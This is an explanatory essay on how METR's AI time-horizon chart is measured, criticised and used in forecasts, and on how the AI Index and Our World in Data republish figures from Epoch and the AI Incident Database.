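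A forecast that only extends the chart adds much less. Suppose METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so that its time horizons are always twice what AI could manage in an ordinary job. Forecasters who extend the trend will predict an inflated figure. METR will then test the next model on similar tasks and get a similarly inflated figure, so the forecast will look accurate. This would show that the trend had continued, but not that the time horizons were too long.

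The LEAP and Cotra forecasts tested whether progress would continue at its old speed, and it turned out to be faster. That finding depends on METR's measurements at the top of the range, where Cotra thought they were noisiest.

Prediction sites can make the same data look like several sources. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* resolves according to a Metaculus question, which resolves according to METR's estimate. Another Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), converts its possible answers into doubling times, with eight hours corresponding to seven months. Traders may have their own information about upcoming models, but they are betting on what METR will report, so their prices can't be used to check METR's methods.

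The chart can also influence the general-AI forecasts indirectly. In December 2026, Metaculus's page for the harder question listed a November timelines update by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, as a reason to expect an earlier date. That group uses METR's time horizons in its model, so a forecaster who moves from 2033 to 2030 after reading the update may be responding to METR's chart without having looked at it.

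## METR's time-horizon chart

METR's chart has one point for each leading AI model. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, and the vertical axis shows its *time horizon*, which is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR published the first version of the chart in March 2025 and added models until May 2026, by which time it had too few hard tasks to measure the best models. In November 2026 it released an update with longer tasks and some that require judgement.

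### From timed tasks to a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every attempt.

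METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and timed their attempts. A task's human time is the *geometric mean* of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) and the ordinary average is two and a half.

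Each AI model then attempts every task several times, because it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR used about eight runs per task in the paper and now uses six. It counts each run as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a level meant to represent human performance.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to each model's results:

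chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. METR's software finds the values of *h* and β that best match the runs.

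Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The logarithms are base 2, so each doubling of task length counts as one step. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the input to σ is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2.

| Human time for the task | Input to σ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
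| 32 hours | −2.4 | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, was close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The curve doesn't show that a model often either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps the chart. A 50% chance of success therefore depends partly on which task the model gets, and repeated runs of the same task add less information than their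 number suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for why success falls with task length, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time. The success rate would then halve with every extra *h*, from 50% at two hours to 25% at four in the example above. The 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR found a larger gap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that short and long tasks are different tasks, so comparing them shows how the risk of failure changes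 during a single task only if long tasks begin much as short ones do. Whether they do is an open empirical question.

### Readings that METR rejects

The hours in a model's "time horizon" measure how difficult a task is for people. METR explains in the FAQ on its page that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, as the name might suggest. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The notes for *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, call the quantity a "planning horizon", but METR doesn't measure planning separately from the other things that make a task take long.

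An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, much less automate every job. METR gives three reasons. The people it timed were new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. Almost all the tasks involve computing. And most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Horizons in other fields can be far shorter. About nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors at METR wrote a list of common misinterpretations. The author reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The author also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

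A company also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is only worth automating if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure reliability that high. The author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

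METR nonetheless expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends resemble each other. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve and, according to the list, they are not fully independent.

Some interpretations concern horizons that no model has reached. Benjamin Todd's *The most important graph in AI* suggests that AIs able to do multi-week tasks could probably complete projects lasting years, such as a PhD thesis, with a little oversight, because people can break those projects into shorter pieces. That may be right, but METR's tasks can't show it, because most months-long human projects need collaboration and no task in the suite involves going back and forth with a person. The METR author therefore thinks there is "no right answer" about whether an AI with a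 three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the models on the chart. Understanding AI, a newsletter, is the source for the GPT-3.5 figure.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval, where available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 30 seconds | – |
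| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | – |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | 16 hours or more | above METR's reliable range |

The horizon grew about 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3, almost twelve doublings in just over six years. In the version of the paper that includes o3, Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days (just under seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

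That interval is much narrower than the ones for individual models because the errors in their estimates tend to go in the same direction. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for AI. If METR picked easy ones, every model would look better, and the whole line would move up without becoming much steeper. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the slope than in any one point. The figure for o3 is 110 minutes in the paper but 92 minutes in tdo's post on the GPT-5 results.

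The slope, however, depends on the years included. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its suite in January 2026, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, put the new pace at tenfold growth a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from about 3.3-fold. According to the post, growth should slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the latest training methods take up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

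Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach that horizon in spring 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, or in spring 2027 with a 3.6-month one.

Most of the tasks in the revised suite were also in the original, so one would expect similar results, and they don't provide an independent check on the original trend. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* counts 155 tasks that are in both public releases of METR's data, out of 170 in the first and 228 in the second.

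### Running out of hard tasks

By late 2025 METR's suite was close to *saturation*, the point at which a test has too few hard items left to tell strong models apart. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate. The METR author wrote of having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and therefore saw little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

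METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals, but METR had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The improvement was short-lived, because in February Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, although Cotra notes that it solved only four reliably.

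When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours. A model that solves most of them is clearly very capable, but its results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, warned that the newest points could be significantly too high or too low. It linked this to the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to track them.

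METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. MIT Technology Review covered the update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised that coverage. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but the results were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

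The judgement results were improving too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. None of the designs was useful, so the bar is presumably lower than usefulness. Such ratings are hard to turn into a trend line, and Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-check tasks.

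### Whether the human times are right

Every time horizon depends on METR's figures for how long people take to complete the tasks, and critics including Nathan Witkin distrust those figures. In the original paper, researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks instead of measuring them. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated times in the larger suite at 29%, or about 66 tasks.

People also failed often at the two groups of longer tasks, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts (51%). METR ignores the failures when it calculates a task's length, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But some failures probably do help indicate a task's length. If a competent engineer gives up after six hours, the task likely takes longer than that.

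ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several corrections. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's decision to leave them out had made AI look less capable. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

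The doubling time is fairly reliable because most of these errors affect every model. If METR overestimated every human time by half, all the horizons would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, few of which have measured times, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

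The choice of people to time matters more than any of these corrections. On some real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Measured in the maintainers' time, a two-hour horizon would be between 7 and 24 minutes. METR acknowledges this and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, but people who quote the number usually omit that qualification.

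### Whether every doubling means the same thing

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then be the same improvement as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They kept METR's logistic curve but replaced the straight line with a *spline*, a smooth curve that can bend, and used the same spline for all 26 AI models.

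The result was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one, so a small improvement in ability can lengthen a model's horizon a lot within this stretch. GPT-4, at four minutes, was near the start of the stretch, and o3 was well past the end, so part of the progress between March 2023 and April 2025 was easier than it looked on the chart.

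Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted results for every family. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The largest gains were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

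They did not dispute the exponential trend. They also scored each model's ability without converting the scores into human time, and the rescaled scores closely matched METR's original points. So METR's chart may track general software ability quite well even where the hours on its axis are off. That would make it more useful for judging whether AI is improving steadily than for understanding what a 15-minute horizon means.

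The METR author had already said that a spline would be better. METR kept the simpler curve partly to keep the method easy to understand. It also had too few tasks to fit more parameters and needed about 300,000 fits to calculate its intervals. Its researchers had tried separate splines for each model, which did no better than the simple curve. The shared spline works because it pools evidence from all the models, but it can't help with tasks longer than 30 hours, where there could be another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

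### Test tasks and real work

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most for the leading models of late 2025. Most involved cybersecurity puzzles or training machine-learning models, two skills that AI companies were deliberately improving. A company could collect more problems of that kind, train on them and sharply raise its horizon. The post argued that the chart measures what the companies already focus on, and so may not reflect other work. It did not accuse any company of training this way to look good on the chart.

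The arithmetic partly supports this worry. With 14 tasks in that range, solving one more raises the success rate there by 7 percentage points. In the two-hour example above, success falls by about 15 points when task length doubles from two hours to four. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon, one more success would lengthen it by about 40%. The real effect would be smaller, because METR fits the curve to the whole suite.

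METR's author largely agrees about the training. Companies can train models by trial and error, called *reinforcement learning*, on any task that a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard. Kwa and colleagues had looked for signs of the problem by rating tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks.

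In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the gap between METR's chart and real work has since become enormous. Naam compared projections based on the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how AI performs on tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

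The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is Naam's projection, not a figure METR reported. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for the Mythos preview. Naam's projections use a formula to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, into time horizons. They extend well beyond the range where METR considers even its own measurements reliable. Comparing 3 hours 6 minutes with the same internal figures gives gaps of about 15-fold and 20-fold, although for a different, earlier model. Naam's largest ratios are therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating the chart than against the chart itself.

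Naam records three objections. The first two are that the Epoch index may not be the right measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. He replies in part by calling on Anthropic to publish comparable data. The third is that employees may sometimes assign tasks that no AI could complete with the information it has, which would limit the success rate. If one task in five were impossible, a model that completed all the others would only just reach 80%, and its 80% horizon could look tiny however capable it was.

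Part of the gap may also come from whose time is counted. If OpenAI and Google count the time their own staff would need, the contractor comparison suggests that horizons would be 5 to 18 times shorter than on METR's scale, even with the same AI abilities. But OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. It seems safe to conclude that the chart overstates how long a task AI can reliably do inside a company, though the evidence doesn't show whether it does so by a factor of 5 or 100.

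Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If the slower growth continues, it will matter more than the size of the gap, because METR's main defence has always been that the growth rate is right even if the horizon lengths are wrong. Four months is a short period, though, and the objection about impossible tasks applies here too, since a ceiling on success would also slow the horizon's growth.

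The METR author says that estimating how much time AI saves would also require knowing how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. METR has studied time savings separately, in a trial of developer productivity.

### Newspapers, investors and AI companies

The chart reached a wide audience in 2026. In *A look at the AI nonprofit METR*, a *New York Times* article, Kevin Roose called it an "industrywide obsession" and described AI researchers and Wall Street investors using it to track the technology. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), published in the Malaysian newspaper *The Star*, appears to be the same article. It describes people studying the chart for signs that the boom was fading or speeding up, "or merely that it confirms what they already believed", and says that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's results.

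According to Nguyen and Fithian, the *New York Times* had earlier called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", and Roose compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nguyen and Fithian think both comparisons overlook that carbon dioxide and chip components are physical quantities people can measure directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on METR's choice of tasks and people.

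They also credit the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The chart appealed both to investors hoping for growth and to campaigners worried about it, because a steep upward trend in ability supports both positions. Neither group therefore had much reason to mention the error bars.

AI companies have adopted METR's unit as well as its results. OpenAI used METR's original tasks as a comparison in its November post about internal work, and Naam took Google's figures from its documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model. These documents may be more useful than further competition for the longest horizon, because they cover work that METR can't see.

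Even careful summaries can misstate the chart's basic result. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI" in a headline, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Newsroom America says in both of its summaries that the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months, and four months fits only the more recent models. One of the summaries cites two articles as its sources, and both are Newsroom America's own digests of the magazine's coverage.

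### *AI 2027* and a line that bends upwards

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of the most influential uses of METR's results. It describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superhuman AI soon afterwards. The group's forecasting model extends the time-horizon trend until AI can take over a company's coding work, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder.

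Whether that happens soon depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose the next doubling takes six months. If every later one also takes six months, ten doublings take five years. If each is 10% quicker than the one before, ten take 3.3 years, and if each is 10% slower, they take eight. If doublings kept getting 10% quicker, an unlimited number would fit within five years, so the horizon would become infinite at the end of that time.

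An AI that could do anything a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which it started to fail. The METR author considers this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but nobody knows when that will begin or how strong the effect will be. In the AI Futures model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. The METR author says that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

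METR's data can't narrow that range much. A bend in the trend line would appear first in the results for the newest models, which have the widest confidence intervals and rely most on human completion times that were estimated rather than measured. A flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes could also cause a temporary bend even if the pace of improvement hadn't changed.

Early results went against the steeper version. In August 2025 β-redex, a commenter on tdo's post, pointed out that the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon METR had reported was still 1.5 hours. The model spread anyway, and METR mentioned in its February progress report that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of it.

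In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because of a different METR figure. After examining internal data at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments slowed development substantially. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

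Outsiders can check the time-horizon chart against METR's published runs, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but they can't check the Anthropic estimate this way because the company had METR redact the most compelling evidence.

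## Reports that republish other people's charts

Figures from Epoch and METR often reach people through larger publications that collect other groups' data. Three of these are especially influential. The AI Index is an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Our World in Data is a website that charts global problems. The International AI Safety Report is a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

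Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) promises an "independently sourced picture" of AI's progress and says that governments, companies and journalists rely on the AI Index. Nearly all of the report's data on AI models and the computers that train them comes from Epoch.

### What each report takes from the curators

The table covers the computing and capabilities parts of the 2026 AI Index, except robotics. A figure counts as Epoch's if its printed source line names Epoch.

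| Part of the AI Index | Figures | Credited to Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 17 | 14 |
| Computing hardware and capacity | 4 | 4 |
| Data centres | 2 | 0 |
| Energy and environment | 13 | 2 |
| Technical performance | 46 | 3 |
| Total | 82 | 23 |

The *Technical Performance* chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) relies mostly on public leaderboards, and none of its 82 figures credits METR. The AI Index has therefore done little to spread METR's time-horizon chart.

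The rule slightly undercounts Epoch's share. A chart of how much text models can take in at once has no source line, and the passage beside it credits "Burnham and Adamczewski". Readers have to follow the link to learn that Epoch published their analysis.

Our World in Data also uses Epoch's database for its charts of training compute. It takes its yearly count of AI incidents from the AI Index, which takes it from the AI Incident Database.

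The International AI Safety Report mostly describes such figures in prose. Its February 2026 edition states that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Those times closely match METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. If the times come from METR, "reliably" means failing about one time in five, which few officials would take it to mean.

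### A fall in the number of notable models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports in its opening summary that the number of notable models released fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. Stanford HAI took its copy of Epoch's database on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the year ended, and warns in a footnote that Epoch keeps adding older models.

Those additions can be large. The 2025 edition of the AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China in 2024. The 2026 edition counts 50 and 30 for 2025 and describes both as declines, so Epoch must have raised its 2024 totals above those numbers in the meantime. Similar additions could easily erase a drop of three models worldwide. Epoch AI allowed for this in its own forecast of model numbers, where the "aggressive" scenario attributed all of the apparent decline since 2021 to reporting lag.

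The same summary changes the meaning of another Epoch estimate by describing it as growth of about 3.3 times a year in the computing power "behind these models". Epoch estimated the total capacity of AI chips from the major designers, and companies use many of those chips to serve customers or run experiments. The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei also start in 2024, two years after the data for Nvidia and Google.

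Reports that use Epoch's data secondhand tend not to name Epoch. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai repeats that 80 of the 95 notable models were released without their training code, citing the AI Index. It adds that only four were "fully open-source", but Stanford HAI's figure of four was for models with open-source *training code*. A summary from a centre at the United Nations University refers to "independently estimated training compute" without saying in that passage who estimated it.

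### How the AI Incident Database counts

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report. Human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for the event to qualify, and they file news stories about the same event under one incident number.

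"Alleged" is an important part of the definition. Most of the database's recent titles include a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors work from news stories and court filings and don't investigate each case themselves.

The count also gives every incident the same weight. One recent entry covers an earthquake alert system that reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey, and another covers a college ceremony where software skipped or misread graduates' names. Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users count as one incident, while two delivery robots that hit Chicago bus shelters two days apart count as two.

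The number of incidents added to the database depends partly on what its editors look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes adding 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton, one of the editors, noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, searched the local press and then worked backwards in time. As a result, 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs and "partly reflect what was researched and processed" in those months.

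This search was useful because the international press had largely ignored these cases. But it also shows that the count can rise because one person was curious, even if such cases have not become more common.

### Why the yearly growth is uncertain

The latest annual figure in the AI Index is 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database existed, so it must sort incidents by when they happened, not when editors added them. The counts for recent years therefore keep rising after publication. At least 37 of the 148 incidents that Atherton lists happened in 2025. Unless the editors also merged or removed some entries, the total for 2025 had reached at least 399 by the end of July, three months after the AI Index came out.

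Earlier editions of the AI Index had the same problem. RockCyber, a cybersecurity firm, repeats the 2025 edition's growth rate of 56.4%, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The 2024 edition reported 123 for that year.

| AI Index edition | Newest year | Year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 | about 93 | 32% |
| 2025 | 233 | about 149 | 56% |
| 2026 | 362 | 233 | 55% |

The last two growth rates were probably calculated differently, although they are similar. The 2025 edition used a recount for the earlier year that was a fifth higher than the figure first published. The 2026 edition gives the same figure for 2024 that Stanford HAI first published, 233, although the editors have continued to add incidents from that year. If a recount had also raised the 2024 figure by a fifth, to about 282, growth in 2025 would have been 28%.

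Comparing each year's first count is fairer, because each year has then had a similar amount of time to accumulate entries. By that method, the count grew 89% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Growth was still fast but had slowed, which the published rates don't show.

Even a consistent count doesn't show whether harm increased or recording became more thorough. Suppose 5,000 events worldwide met the definition in each year. If the database captured 4.7% of them in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, it would show the same increase, from 233 to 362, even though harm hadn't increased. Journalists have also become more interested in AI, so an event that a local paper would once have reported as an ordinary scam may now appear as an AI scam.

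Some evidence suggests that the increase is not due only to the editors' efforts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. An editor's research project could not have caused that rise, but growing press attention could have, because the monitor relies on news reports. The monitor's average is equivalent to about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's figure, so the number of AI incidents depends heavily on who collects them.

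The same chapter has a measure that doesn't depend on journalists. In a survey of businesses by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. But among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at organisations that already had them. The survey relies on companies noticing and admitting their problems, and it would miss most scams against private individuals, which were the largest group in Atherton's list. So harm from AI has probably increased, but the 55% figure is a poor estimate of how much.

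### What happened to the warnings

Stanford HAI's chapter explains that manual review slows additions to the database, that coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases, and that totals for past years change. It doesn't mention that editors' research projects can produce clusters of entries. The "Top Takeaways" at the front of the full report describe incidents as "rising sharply" and include none of the chapter's warnings.

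Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) repeats two of the warnings, that the database probably misses incidents and that its totals may change. The first is about the level of the count and suggests that the situation is worse than the chart shows. It omits Atherton's warning about the trend, which gives a reason to think that part of the rise may not be real. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data also both drop the word "alleged", describing cases where AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm".

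Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) kept some outdated wording. The word "controversies" in its title probably comes from AIAAIC, a different collection of incidents and controversies that the AI Index used until 2023. The chart also still illustrated the data with a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering, an example from 2022.

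News outlets presented the incident count differently. AI News named the AI Incident Database as the source and noted that the OECD's automated monitor collects incidents more broadly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gave the same numbers but attributed the increase to "a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings", which is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. Particle.news' *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Finds Adoption Surging* (2026) presented the 362 incidents as part of "a rise in real‑world harms", treating a count of reported allegations as a measurement of harm.

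The database's entries also reached a policy document through MIT, where researchers use language models to sort the incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the results have been part of reporting on incident trends in *Time* magazine and the international Red Cross federation's 2026 *World Disasters Report*. Sorting by severity helps because a simple count gives a misread name the same weight as a failed earthquake warning. But it can't correct for which events the press covered or the editors chose to research, so any trend over time needs the same warning as the original count.

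### What republication adds and what it removes

The republishers provide comparisons and archived copies that the original curators often don't. Stanford HAI put the AI Incident Database beside the OECD's monitor and the business survey, and readers can learn more from the comparison than from any of the three alone. Our World in Data offers the numbers as a download, with a suggested citation and a dated archive copy. Because the database changes all the time, the archive copy lets someone checking a 2026 article in 2030 see the figures its author saw.

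Republication in a large report also suggests that experts have checked the numbers, but experts miss some errors. The 2026 AI Index compares the water used to run OpenAI's GPT-4o model for a year with the drinking water of 1.2 million people in one part of the report and 12 million in another. Its chart puts the drinking water of 12 million people at 1.314 million kilolitres a year, which is only about 0.3 litres per person per day. The 1.2 million figure must be the right one, because it works out to 3 litres a day.

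Losing the error ranges is the most serious problem with republishing charts. Stanford HAI's charts show Epoch's compute estimates as plain dots. Stanford HAI explains in a footnote how Epoch makes them, including that it sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores, but not how far off the estimates can be. Mistakes also remain in a report once it is published. Anthropic later said that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high, but the charts in the April edition will stay as they are.

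The original work also gets less credit when a chart is republished. Our World in Data's short credit line rightly names the AI Incident Database first, but the full citation for the 2026 data lists 23 people who worked on the AI Index and nobody from the database.

Warnings can survive republication if they are short and attached to the chart. In August 2023, a *Time* article on why AI progress was unlikely to slow down included a chart of Epoch's training-compute data and kept the note about possible error in the estimates.

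Even when a report copies a chart's accuracy warning, the warning can go out of date. Our World in Data's version of the compute chart has carried a note that most estimates should be accurate within a factor of 2, or a factor of 5 for recent models whose developers disclosed little. Since June 2024, Epoch has labeled even its most confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of 3.

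## Did repetition produce citation cascades or false consensus?

Citation cascades formed around several of these figures, mostly short chains in the press. False consensus is more widespread, because many apparently separate claims rely on the same few datasets.

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* describes three distortions: citation bias (neglecting contrary evidence), amplification (adding support without adding data) and invention (making evidence out of citation alone, including by changing what a source meant). The ratings below are judgements based on publicly visible chains of repetition.

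| Figure | Citation bias | Amplification | Invention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Half of AI researchers" | Strong | Strong | Strong | Cascade and false consensus |
| Growth of training compute | Little | Strong | Occasional | False consensus, plus a cascade around the old 3.4-month figure |
| The 10²⁶ threshold | None found | Strong | None found | False consensus at most |
| Metaculus's AGI dates | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | False consensus |
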